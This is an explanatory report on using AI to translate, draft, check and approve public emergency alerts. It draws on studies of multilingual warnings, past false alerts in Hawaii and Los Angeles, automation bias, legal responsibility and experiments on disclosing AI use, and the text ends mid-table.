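
### Why Spanish phone alerts use fixed templates

The Weather Service sends all its Wireless Emergency Alerts in English and Spanish, using fixed templates for the Spanish. Phone companies don't support every character that Spanish uses, so the agency worked with FEMA and the FCC to write templates that avoid the unsupported ones. The agency's own systems have the same limit, because they use an old text standard built around the unaccented Latin alphabet.

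Without its accent, the Spanish *llegó* ("it arrived") becomes *llego* ("I arrive"), though a reader can usually guess which is right. Vietnamese uses accents to distinguish many words, and the old standard can't represent Chinese at all. Better translation software won't help until the alerting systems can transmit these accents and characters.

Besides avoiding the wrong characters, templates let translators check a fixed sentence once, with as many native speakers as they like, before anyone needs it. FCC (2025) rules extend this approach to more languages by requiring participating phone companies to support templates in English, the 13 next most common languages and American Sign Language. The companies have until June 12, 2028, to comply, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026).

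The rules cover test alerts and eight weather hazards, such as tornadoes and flash floods. The FCC declined to adopt templates for evacuation or shelter-in-place orders, which counties send. GAO found that between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts in English only. A Spanish speaker in the town below the dam might therefore get a flash flood warning in Spanish from the Weather Service and the evacuation order in English from the county.

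Partial information can be deadly. *¿Aviso o Alerta?* describes a Spanish-speaking family who heard storm sirens in May 2013 and took shelter from a tornado in a storm drain. They had no warning in Spanish about the flash flood, and they died in it. Before an emergency, a county could use a model to draft Spanish versions of its evacuation templates, have local Spanish speakers correct them, and store them without characters that its alert system doesn't support. That would be safer than translating an evacuation order for the first time during a flood.

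### Writing a warning directly in several languages

A model could also write each warning directly in the reader's language from the incident facts, without starting from an English message. *CrisiLangs* tests this in English, Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. Gonella, Menini and Guerini started with the 1,000 practice warnings that experts had reviewed for CrisiText, the English collection. For each of the other four languages, one native speaker translated all 1,000, and the team changed the emergency number from 911 to 112 for European readers. They then trained a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on all five languages.

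One native speaker of each language, with experience in crisis communication, judged the results for 50 events. From three drafts at a time, the judges picked the one that was most grammatical and best suited to the task. In every language, they most often chose drafts made at the lowest temperature, the setting that produced the least random text. An agency using such a tool should probably keep the temperature low.

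The results for Bulgarian were worse. When the prompt included safety instructions, the Bulgarian judge rejected all three drafts for 13 of the 50 events because of errors in the text. The automatic scores did not reflect this. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a draft shares with the human translation, was 0.283 with the instructions and 0.281 without them.

Four of the five judges preferred the model without safety instructions in its prompt. In CrisiText, instructions had helped with hazards that were new to the model, but this model had been trained on the kinds of hazard it was tested on. The instructions were also machine-translated and made the prompt much longer, which may have worsened a small model's output. They are still worth including for an unfamiliar hazard, but an agency should test them in each language.

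*CrisiLangs* did not compare warnings written directly in the target language with translations of a finished English warning, so it can't show which are better. Its process also still relied on translation, because Google's software translated the incident facts before the model received them. If the software had changed "north" to "south", the model would have written a fluent warning with the wrong direction.

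For an official alert, translating the approved English looks safer for now than having a model write a separate warning in each language. A bilingual colleague can compare the translation with the English line by line, and the English already states what people should do. A model that writes five warnings from the same facts might produce a Greek one that says to leave and a German one that says to get ready.

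Length is a problem with either method. The human translations in *CrisiLangs* averaged 331 characters in Greek, while the English originals averaged 269. At that rate, a 300-character English alert would take about 370 characters in Greek, over the American limit of 360. An official who plans to translate an alert should keep the English well under the limit, or the translator will have to decide which instruction to cut.

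### Languages with little written text

Models learn a language from examples, so they usually do worse in languages with fewer examples. *CrisiLangs* cites a 2026 study by Ticona and Anastasopoulos, who tested translation systems and language models on crisis texts in 30 languages. Quality fell substantially, particularly for languages with little digital text and for translations out of English, which is the direction most American warnings need.

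The Weather Service doesn't expect its current method to work for many Indigenous and Alaska Native languages. These languages are mainly spoken, and no large collection of text exists to train a model. A recorded message from someone in the community may be quicker to produce and easier to trust. The agency is considering audio versions of its translated warnings and exploring whether AI could quickly produce warnings in American Sign Language.

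The way agencies choose languages for translation can leave out small communities. The Weather Service gives priority to a language if at least 200,000 of its speakers have limited English and they make up more than 35% of all its speakers in the country. Ten languages qualified, including Arabic and Vietnamese. This is a sensible way to reach the most people on a small budget, but a village of 400 can never meet the threshold on its own, even if nobody there reads English. Local offices would have to find such places themselves, and the agency's map of languages by forecast area could help.

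When no reliable translation is possible, simple English may be the best substitute. *CrisiLangs* mentions work by Castaldo and colleagues, who trained a small model to turn crisis messages into simplified English for people who share no other language. "Go up the hill now" is easier for an English learner to understand than "evacuate to higher elevations immediately", and an official can check it without a translator.

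### Chatbots matched to Florida residents

People who speak the same language may need different warnings. Someone who grew up in Mexico City may know what to do in an earthquake but not where to shelter from a tornado. Gaviria Pabón, in *La Voz de la Experiencia*, argues that agencies should stop treating Spanish speakers as one group and write for particular communities and hazards.

A model could produce versions of a warning for different audiences at little expense. *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a form of this with 441 Florida residents, roughly a third each Black, Hispanic and white. Participants imagined that a hurricane was forecast for the coming weeks and talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for at least five minutes. Some got a formal chatbot and others an informal one that used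 slang and emojis.

The chatbot also adapted to the ethnicity of about half of the Black and Hispanic participants. It used a culturally familiar name, suggested culturally relevant items for an emergency kit and stressed family unity. It offered Hispanic participants a choice of language. All the white participants got the general version.

The formal tone made the chatbot seem about 0.58 of a point more credible on a seven-point scale, but a full point less friendly. People tended to rate the chatbot about 0.45 of a point less credible for each point less friendly they found it, so the net gain in credibility was only 0.58 − 0.45 = 0.13 of a point.

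Tailoring had an even smaller effect. It raised people's sense that the information suited their community by 0.21 of a point, and each point of that was associated with 0.14 more credibility, which implies an indirect effect on credibility of about 0.03 of a point. Among Black and Hispanic participants alone, those who felt the information suited their community better also tended to see the chatbot as friendlier.

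People who found the chatbot credible were more willing to look for official information and share it, and felt better prepared. The experiment can't show that credibility was the cause, because people who already trust the government may give high ratings on all these questions. It also had no comparison group that read an ordinary web page, so it can't show that the chatbot was worth building.

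Ethnicity is also only a rough guide to what a person needs in a hurricane. A Black retiree on the tenth floor needs different advice from a Black farmer with horses, and neighbours in the same mobile home park need the same advice whatever their ethnicity. An agency would probably do better to adapt a page for people without cars, people who use oxygen at home or people who arrived last year. Residents could then choose the version they need without telling the government their race.

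### Climate RADAR's personal instructions

Lim's Climate RADAR goes further and tailors the recommended action during the emergency. It first calculates a risk score for each area from four ingredients: the hazard (*H*), how many people are exposed (*E*), how vulnerable they are (*V*) and signs of how they are behaving (*S*):

risk = α*H* + β*E* + γ*V* + δ*S*

Past disasters help set the weights α to δ, which can differ between a flood and a heatwave. A language model then writes advice for each person, and software checks it against the risk score and a set of rules. Uncertain or potentially harmful cases go to a human operator.

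Lim tested the system with computer replays of past floods and heatwaves, a user study and a pilot in one city. Participants rated the mental workload of following its advice at 41.2 out of 100, compared with 58.7 for ordinary alerts. In the pilot, giving each volunteer team its own role cut duplicated assignments by 26%. This coordination could reduce duplication even if the wording of the messages had no effect.

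The share of people who acted rose overall, but that figure hid differences between groups. Lim reports how those differences changed as the team made the advice easier to use.

| Version | Everyone | Older people | Recent migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate RADAR | 78% | 63% | 66% |
| With simpler words and pictures | 79% | 71% | 73% |
| With step-by-step directions to shelters as well | 80% | 75% | 77% |

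These improvements make sense because older people and migrants had struggled with unfamiliar terms and with finding the shelters, and everyone could receive them in the same message. The exact figures are less certain. The user study had 52 people, so each of these groups must have been small, and Lim gives the final gap between groups as 5 percentage points in one place and 7 in another.

One of the system's limits on sending could lead people to doubt a real warning. In the first two minutes, the system alerts no more than 20% of the people at risk, and it reaches the rest as it becomes more certain. This would limit the damage from a false alert, but at least four out of five people at risk would get no alert at first. If a woman runs next door to say that the dam is failing, her neighbour may check his phone, find no alert and decide that she is mistaken.

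Another rule caps follow-up alerts to older people and those with limited mobility at two an hour, to avoid tiring them. They could therefore miss a third alert about the closure of a road they were about to take, and they will have the most trouble turning back.

### When neighbours compare their messages

People who receive a warning usually talk it over before they act, so an agency should expect neighbours to compare messages. If one family receives a message to leave by Oak Street and another receives one to stay upstairs, both have a reason to wait. Both instructions might be right, because one family lives on the ground floor and the other on the fourth, but neither message gives that reason.

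The more versions of a warning a model writes, the more likely it is to change an instruction in at least one of them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of changing an instruction each time it adapts a message, and that the errors are independent. If it writes a separate version for each of 50 households on a street, the chance that at least one household gets a changed instruction is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If it instead writes one version in each of five languages, the chance of at least one changed instruction is about 5%, and an official has only five texts to check.

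For an urgent alert, then, the agency should fix the facts and the instruction once and adapt only what surrounds them. In the town below the dam, the messages could differ like this:

| What can change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Spanish, Vietnamese or simple English | Street names, times and direction |
| Explanation | "A dam failure can send a wall of water through the town" for newcomers | The danger and how likely it is |
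| Practical help | A telephone number for wheelchair transport | The destination and when to leave |

When people need different instructions, one message can include them all and explain when each applies, such as "Go to high ground. If you can't reach it, go to the fourth floor or above." Everyone then sees the whole plan and can tell which part is for them. Updates should appear in every language at the same time. If a shelter fills up and only the English page changes, families relying on the Spanish page may drive to a shelter that has no room for them.

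## Checking and approving a message before it is sent

Once every version of a warning is written, someone has to decide whether it can be sent. Agencies have published AI-made pictures without checking them properly, and they have also sent badly mistaken alerts without using AI. Both kinds of failure are useful for designing the check, because the same tired staff handle AI-written drafts, using the same menus and maps as for any other draft.

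### An Idaho map and an Alabama hurricane graphic

On January 3, 2026, the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed the stronger gusts missing "Whata Bod", to the south. Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'* that neither place exists and that several other names on the map were also wrong. Observers had spotted the odd names, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*.

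The office had used generative AI to draw the base map under its forecast. It deleted the post on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it, and the agency says it posted corrected versions. A spokeswoman described the names as "illegible", although people could read them. The agency told Mellen that it does not often use AI for public material but does not prohibit it. The agency's office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast in November with misspelled places and the logo of Google's Gemini, but the agency did not confirm that AI had made that forecast.

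After Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager in Alabama wanted people to concentrate on the risk to the county. According to Bittle, he asked a chatbot for help and published a graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. Nine months earlier, Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, had told Mellen that he didn't think anyone would use generative AI for a forecast that directly affected public safety. Laura Myers at the University of Alabama, who heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, said that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", but that the graphic was not accurate. The manager would have found the error hard to notice because the graphic supported the point he already wanted to make.

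Each agency published a picture that someone with the right map or forecast could have rejected in minutes. Anyone with a list of Idaho towns could have caught Whata Bod, but only a person who understood the forecast could have seen that the wind was in the wrong place. These cases are better evidence about approval than about how often a model's text is wrong, because image generators can garble lettering in ways that language models rarely do. A language model working from an incident report will usually spell the towns correctly, and its mistakes are more likely to involve real places.

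### The Hawaii missile alert

The best-documented false alert in the United States, Hawaii's missile alert of January 13, 2018, came from a template. Wiley (2018) gave the FCC its investigators' first account in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. At 8:05 am, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began an unannounced missile drill by phoning the officers who had just come on duty and playing them a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill", which did not belong in the drill's script. The new shift's supervisor had misunderstood the plan and was not there to oversee the officers.

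One officer later reported hearing only "This is not a drill". The officer picked the live missile alert from a menu that mixed live and test templates. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and the warning went out across the state at 8:07.

The software's confirmation question could not have helped, because the officer was sure. Its wording was the same for tests and real alerts, and the software did not show the message again. The other officers who heard the recording knew that it was an exercise, but the agency let one person send the alert without consulting them. The FCC concluded in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert. The state's review blamed weak management controls and poor software design as well as human factors, according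 to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

Correcting the alert took 38 minutes. The officer's own phone sounded at 8:08, and the agency cancelled the alert at 8:12. Cancelling an alert stops further broadcasts, but it does not remove the message from people's phones or tell them they are safe. The agency denied the threat on social media at 8:20. The governor shared that post at 8:24, after a delay because he did not know his Twitter password. At 8:27, staff met to discuss a second phone alert. Once they got through to FEMA, everyone agreed on the right category in 45 seconds. An official then had to write the correction, which went out at 8:45.

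The agency now requires two qualified officers to validate every alert and test, and it keeps a correction ready to send. The FCC also advised it to leave "This is not a drill" out of future tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

### The Los Angeles evacuation alert

On January 9, 2025, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires began, Los Angeles County staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near a new blaze, the Kenneth Fire. They targeted it correctly, but the software lost the target area, and at 3:56 pm the warning went to nearly 10 million people. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025) explains that the outline of the evacuation area never reached IPAWS, the national alert system, and that the county's alerting software did not warn staff that it was missing.

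Staff cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. The alert's vague wording about the location had made matters worse, because people far from the fire could not tell that the warning was meant for someone else.

Genasys, which makes the software, traced the fault to one version of its user interface and suspected a network disruption, but could not reproduce it. Los Angeles County (2025) said in a letter to Congress that the software now warns staff when an alert is about to cover the whole county. This is a better safeguard than a repair to one suspected fault, because nobody has confirmed the cause and the warning should work whatever makes the outline disappear.

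ABC News' *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes a county official who had already complained to Genasys on January 7 that the map showed two target zones while a separate monitoring service showed only one alert. That may have been a different fault, but the official's method of comparing what the agency meant to send with what actually went out is a good way to detect both.

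The county's main review of its fire alerts left out the mistake. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, one official said the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. The county formally answered that Garcia's office had already dealt with the matter, but Garcia's report had suggested that the county's reviewers investigate it further.

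### Checks for software to make first

Software should check a draft before any person does, because it compares names and numbers quickly and doesn't get tired. Each check in this table would have caught at least one of the mistakes described so far, or a very similar one.

| Check | What the software compares | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place names | The draft with a gazetteer (an official list of places) and a map | "Whata Bod" | A real road that is under water |
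| Times | Start, expiry and next update with the clock | An alert that expires before it starts | A wrong arrival time for the flood |
| Links and phone numbers | The draft with the agency's own list | The website of a county with the same name | The right page with last week's advice |
| Length | The finished text with the limits of 90 and 360 characters | An instruction cut off at the end | A short message with no instruction |
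| Alert area | The outline IPAWS received with the one the official drew | A missing outline | An outline around the wrong streets |
| Live or test | The chosen template with the system in use | A live template in a training system | An officer who thinks a drill is real |

Software can use a gazetteer to confirm that Oak Street exists, but it also needs a map to confirm that the street runs through the alert area or leads out of it. Neither check works on words inside a picture unless another program extracts the text first. An agency that wants AI to decorate its maps should let ordinary mapping software add the place names.

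The software should retrieve the outline of the alert area from the alerting system instead of using the copy in the drafting tool, and show roughly how many people live inside it. An official who expects to warn 12,000 people will stop if the software shows 10 million.

Alerts can reach people outside the target area even when the outline is correct. Phone companies must normally deliver alerts no more than 0.1 miles beyond the outline, but the rules exempt alerts that identify the area by a county code instead. Phones that can compare their own location with the outline often show alerts they should suppress. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) describes tests with 37 emergency agencies in 2022 in which more than two-thirds of such phones failed to suppress these alerts, in some cases probably because their owners had switched location services off.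 A draft that tells people to leave "this area" and relies on the map to define it will therefore alarm some people who are safe where they are.

The expiry time is also worth checking. Garcia's office attributed the duplicate and late alerts in Los Angeles partly to alerts that stayed active for a long time. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates so that anyone who gets a warning late can see how old it is.

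Only a few faults should stop a message, such as a missing instruction, a missing outline or too many characters. The official should be able to override the outline requirement by typing "whole county", since some emergencies affect everyone there. Other problems should appear as short notes beside the draft. Some notes may be mistaken, for example when a new shelter is not in the gazetteer yet, and staff who see ten mistaken notes on every alert will learn to click past them. Wiley reported that Hawaii's templates already made it easy to click through without concentrating on the text.

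The FCC (2026) has proposed retiring the 90-character version, so the length limits may soon change. For now, the software has to check both limits.

### How a person checks the draft

Next, someone who did not write the draft compares it with the incident record. This procedure takes a few minutes with practice:

1. Before opening the draft, the reviewer reads the incident record and writes down the hazard, the area and the protective action.
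2. The reviewer compares the draft's instruction and area with those notes, then checks every direction, time, number and "not" against the record.
3. The reviewer looks for anything essential in the record that the draft leaves out, such as a closed bridge.
4. Someone reads the instruction and area aloud to the commander at the scene, who confirms or corrects them.
5. The official with authority to warn sees the final text, the map and the number of people inside the area, and approves or rejects the message.

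Reading the message back to the scene is worth the time because the record may be wrong. In Los Angeles County, a request for an alert normally travels by radio from the field to a dispatcher, who contacts the county's round-the-clock watch centre. During a large emergency, a county representative at the command post passes it on instead. Somebody could mishear a street name at any of these steps, and a draft that matched the record would repeat the mistake. The county reduces this risk by giving evacuation zones standard names. Previously, staff drew each area by hand, a method the county calls "prone to errors".

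The reviewer also needs the original evidence, because a colleague's summary can make an invented fact look established. *'Almost Started a War'* (Novak, 2026) describes a CNN report that the US military planned to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot used by an analyst invented a claim that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The military backed out at the last minute. Few details are public, but the claim got past at least one trained person and into an operational plan. A county official who reads "ammonia confirmed" in the incident record should be able to see who confirmed it.

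The text of a warning should not change after approval. Alerting systems can already detect changes with a digital signature. Software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the message, and encrypts it with a private key that only the sender holds. The receiving system decrypts the hash with the matching public key and compares it with a hash of the message it received. If even one letter has changed, the two will not match. An agency could calculate the first hash at the moment of approval, so that the comparison would reveal whether a program had later shortened or reworded the text.

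IPAWS already requires digital signatures, and the FCC has proposed that broadcasters reject any CAP-format alert that lacks one. This rule would rarely block valid alerts, since only 23 of the 20,682 broadcasters and other participants in a 2023 national test reported trouble with signatures. But it would not have stopped Hawaii's false missile alert, because an authorised agency sent it.

An official who works alone could arrange for a neighbouring county or the state to provide the second reader. California's warning centre can send alerts for any of the state's 58 counties, and it did so for Los Angeles County for almost three weeks after the false alert. The county supplied the wording and the area, and the centre sent each message after the county confirmed the details.

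Staff need to practice these arrangements, or they may stop good alerts along with bad ones. ProPublica identified 15 major disasters and found completed reviews of the local response for 11. Nine of those reviews listed a lack of training or planning in sending alerts as a key problem. In California's Sonoma County, officials sent no IPAWS phone alerts during fires that killed two dozen people, because they had a "limited understanding" of the system. The county later expanded its emergency office from 5 people to 20 and gave one of them the job of alerting the public.

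### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to reject it. Researchers call this automation bias, and it takes two forms. A reviewer may follow a wrong suggestion, such as an evacuation route that the record lists as closed, or may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded to the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always correct.

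Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%.

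Neither experiment involved emergency alerts, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many errors an alert reviewer would miss. A mammogram is also harder to judge than a report of a closed road, which the reviewer can look up. But the radiologists weren't under the time pressure of an approaching flood. An alert sender told Rolling Stone that the responsibility "sits on you" and that some people freeze. Someone in that state would welcome a finished draft that only needed approval.

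The reviewer should write down the protective action from the incident record before seeing the draft. Suppose the record lists Oak Street as the evacuation route and Main Street as closed, but the draft tells people to leave by Main Street. A reviewer who has just written "leave by Oak Street" has a reason to question the draft. If they read the draft first, they may search the record for support and mistake the mention of Main Street for confirmation.

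An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in practice drafts. If it hides 20 wrong instructions among 60 drafts and the reviewers find 14, they caught 70%. The exercise should run on a separate training system with a clear label on every screen, because a 2018 drill in Hawaii led an employee to send the public a false missile alert.

### How many errors survive review

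The number of dangerous errors that reach the public depends on how often drafts contain one and how often reviewers catch it:

errors sent = number of drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that 2% of 1,000 drafts contain one dangerous error each.

| Review | Drafts with an error | Share caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with time to check | 20 | 90% | 2 |
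| One reviewer in a hurry | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Two hurried reviewers who each check the record | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| Two hurried reviewers, the second mostly trusting the first | 20 | 55% | 9 |

In this example, a hurried reviewer lets through five times as many errors, even though the model is just as good. Adding a second hurried reviewer halves the remaining errors, but only if they check the message against the record from scratch. A second reviewer who assumes the first was careful finds just a tenth of the errors the first one missed. Experts found wrong advice in 0.5% of CrisiText's practice warnings, and at that rate a single hurried reviewer would still let through two or three errors per 1,000 warnings.

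The same sum can compare a model with an official who writes alone. The model's drafts are safer only if

model's error rate × (1 − catch rate for its drafts) < official's error rate × (1 − catch rate for the official's drafts)

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors in a colleague's rough draft but only 60% in a model's polished one. Because they miss 10% of the colleague's errors and 40% of the model's, the model must make no more than a quarter as many errors to be as safe. An agency that buys a more accurate tool could therefore send out more mistakes if its staff stop reading carefully.

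Checking also takes time that the public may need. In the leaking dam example, the model's draft allowed a household to set out at minute 82, three minutes before its deadline. A second review that takes two minutes leaves the household enough time to escape, but one that takes five does not. The two reviewers could save time by working at the same time, as long as both use the record. If the danger is only minutes away, the agency should send an approved template and have the second reader confirm only the facts the official filled in.

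### Who is responsible for the message

State law and local plans give particular officials the legal power to warn the public, and using a model does not transfer that power to the software company or the employee who typed the prompt. In practice, several people share the work. A fire commander may choose the evacuation zones, a county employee may write the alert, and another may send it. The plan should specify who can reject the wording, because each of them could reasonably assume someone else had checked it.

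An official may have only a minute to approve the corrected alert about the leaking dam, which contains about ten separate facts, including the closed bridge. That leaves about six seconds per fact, which is enough to read it but not to look it up. An official who signs in that time can truthfully say that they believe the danger is real, accept the instruction and have the authority to send the alert, but not that they personally verified the bridge closure.

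The approval form should name three people: the person who confirmed the facts, the person who compared the draft with the record, and the official who authorised the message. Otherwise, the person who sent the message tends to get the blame. Hawaii's agency fired the officer who sent the false missile alert, and its administrator resigned, although investigators had also found that the safeguards were inadequate.

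Someone harmed by a wrong warning may be able to win damages, depending on the state. American law generally protects governments from liability when officials make a judgement, such as whether to evacuate, but often gives less protection when they carelessly carry out an established routine. A court might see approving a draft without reading it as that kind of carelessness, particularly if the agency's procedure required someone to read it.

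Vendors usually accept little responsibility. OpenAI, for example, has told users in its standard terms to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and has not guaranteed that the output is correct. After the Los Angeles alert, Genasys called the event "a breakdown in alert targeting" and attributed it to a complex environment of changing conditions, overlapping systems and difficult decisions. Garcia's office called it a software failure. An agency should settle questions of responsibility in the contract, which can also require the vendor to keep logs, give notice before changing the model and help with any investigation.

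Good records matter because people and machines may both be unable to explain a mistake afterwards. The Hawaii officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators had to work from a written statement that the agency passed on. In Los Angeles, the company could not make the fault happen again. For each message, the agency should keep:

- the incident facts, with the source and time of each
- the model's name and version, its instructions and its first draft
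- the reviewers' changes and the results of the software checks
- the three names, with the time each person finished
- the final text and outline, as the alerting system received them, and any correction.

Software can save most of this without slowing anyone down. It should also keep rejected drafts, since they are the only evidence of what reviewers caught.

### What the rules require

The current federal rules on risky uses of AI come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It combines the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into one "high-impact" category, and requires minimum safeguards for it. These include testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight, and agencies had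 365 days to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

Whether drafting a warning counts as high-impact is debatable. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* explains that AI use is high-impact when the output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. If an official chooses the protective action and the model only arranges approved wording, the agency could argue that the official's decision is the basis. But residents act on the wording, so if the model changed a direction, it would affect their safety no matter who decided to evacuate. The case for counting the Weather Service's automatic translations as high-impact is stronger, because nobody reads them before publication. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard,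 for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work, but FedScoop found that hardly any agencies had done so.

The memo does not bind the counties and cities that send most evacuation orders. To use IPAWS, they must sign an agreement with FEMA, get their state's approval for the kinds of alert they may send, and train their staff. Congress wanted firmer controls, but Garcia's office reported in May 2025 that FEMA had still not fully set up certification for users and software vendors, five years after the law required improvements. An agency with no state or local policy to follow has to write its own. Boston's 2023 guidelines for city employees are a reasonable start. They told staff to fact-check everything that generative AI produces, especially for public communication, but they were not written for warnings that must go out within minutes.

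The European Union's AI Act classes AI that sorts emergency calls or dispatches fire crews, police and ambulances as high-risk, but it does not list drafting public warnings as a high-risk use. A tool that did both jobs would have to meet the high-risk rules for the first. Those rules require developers to build systems that people can properly oversee, and the person in charge must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. An agency whose drafting tool falls outside the high-risk list could still write the same requirement into its contract, and use planted errors to test whether the tool meets it before paying. Human review also affects one of the Act's labelling duties.

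## Telling the public that AI was used

Once officials have approved a message, they must decide whether to tell readers that AI helped write it. They can say so in the message, answer honestly if someone asks, or say nothing.

| Choice | What the agency gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose at once | Nobody can accuse it of hiding anything | Readers may believe the message less, and the label takes up space |
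| Disclose if asked | The message stays short and the answer is honest | A reporter may ask first and present the answer as a discovery |
| Say nothing | Readers judge the message by its content and sender | Trust in the agency may fall much further if the truth comes out |

Most people favour labels when researchers ask about them, but in most experiments they rate a message slightly lower once it has one.

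### What a label did to genuine CDC posts

Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the choice on 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Each person saw four posts about antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss. All four came from the CDC's Instagram account and, as far as the researchers knew, were the work of people. The only difference between the five groups was what they learned about AI:

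- One group saw no mention of it.
- One saw a badge and a caption denying that the CDC had used AI.
- One saw "This message was edited by AI".
- One saw "This message was generated by AI".
- The last group saw no mention until the end, when they read that news reports had found the CDC using AI for posts like these and choosing not to disclose it.

Disclosing the use of AI early, in a label shown with the post, lowered ratings of the message's credibility by 0.18 of a point on a seven-point scale, the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 and its expertise by 0.19. When the CDC disclosed late, its trustworthiness was rated 0.50 of a point lower than when it disclosed early. The word "edited" did no better than "generated", and denying the use of AI was not significantly better than saying nothing about it. People did not rate the CDC as significantly more transparent when it disclosed early than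 when it said nothing.

Long and colleagues found that early disclosure did small but statistically significant harm to both the message and its source, although they write in their discussion that it harmed only the message.

They also asked two factual questions about each post and reported that people who saw an early label learned 17% less. That overstates the loss, because the 17% is a drop in the *odds* of a correct answer. Their statistical model gives a coefficient of −0.19 for the label, and e^−0.19 is about 0.83. If people would otherwise answer 80% of the questions correctly, the odds are 4 to 1. Cutting them by 17% gives about 3.3 to 1, or 77% correct. Over eight questions, that is about 0.25 fewer correct answers. The badge itself probably didn't distract people, because those who saw a similar badge denying the use of AI learned as much as those who saw no badge.

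The posts were the same in every group, so the experiment measures the effect of the label, not the quality of AI writing. If a model wrote a clearer post, that might more than offset the label's effect. The topics were also not urgent. Readers can ignore a post about hearing loss, but when a warning says a dam may fail, they have to decide whether to believe it.

### The odds of being found out

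These figures allow a rough estimate of when silence would cost an agency less trust than disclosure. Early disclosure costs 0.18 of a point for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out, and about 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.68 if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of exposure, silence is cheaper on average only when

*q* × 0.68 < 0.18, or *q* < 26%

A public agency's chance of exposure over several years is probably higher than that. Reporters can request its records, and in many places the law requires it to hand them over. Staff can reveal that AI was used. AI tools can also leave traces, as one did in the references of the US children's health report. People are most likely to investigate how an agency wrote a message after it turns out to be wrong, when losing more trust would do the agency the most harm.

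The calculation gives a point of trust the same value no matter when the agency loses it, and it leaves out the small loss in learning. It also leaves out a public body's duty to be honest with people, which applies even when the odds favour hiding its use of AI.

But the group that learned late also learned that the CDC had deliberately kept quiet. An agency could avoid that part of the damage without labelling every message by publishing a page that explains which messages it uses AI for and who checks them. That explanation would already be public if a reporter later asked about an alert. Long and colleagues didn't test such a page, so how much trust it would save is a guess.

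### What readers think "AI-generated" means

A label does harm partly because readers take it to mean more than the agency intends. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in total. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. Readers were reacting to the AI label itself, since it made little difference whether the headline was true or whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

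The second experiment, in the United States and Britain, looked for the reason. Before reading the headlines, some people got one of three definitions of "AI-generated":

| Definition | What readers learned | Did the label still lower ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
| Medium | A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
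| Strong | AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Yes |
| None | Nothing | Yes, by about as much as with the strong definition |

So without an explanation, people reacted as if no journalist had been involved. A resident who reads "AI-generated" on a flood warning may also assume that no engineer has looked at the dam. The medium definition is close to a careful agency's process, in which an official supplies the facts, a model writes a draft and someone checks it.

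This seems to conflict with the result for "edited" in the CDC experiment. The results probably differ because Altay and Gilardi gave people a full definition, asked them a question about it and then repeated it, while Long and colleagues changed a single word. An alert only has room for the word, so the explanation has to come earlier, perhaps in the leaflet that explains the evacuation zones.

### Why the experiments differ

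The results are easier to compare as percentages of each rating scale's range. For example, a fall of 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 0.18 ÷ 6, or 3%.

| Experiment | What people read | What they rated | Change with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | CDC posts | Credibility | −3.0% |
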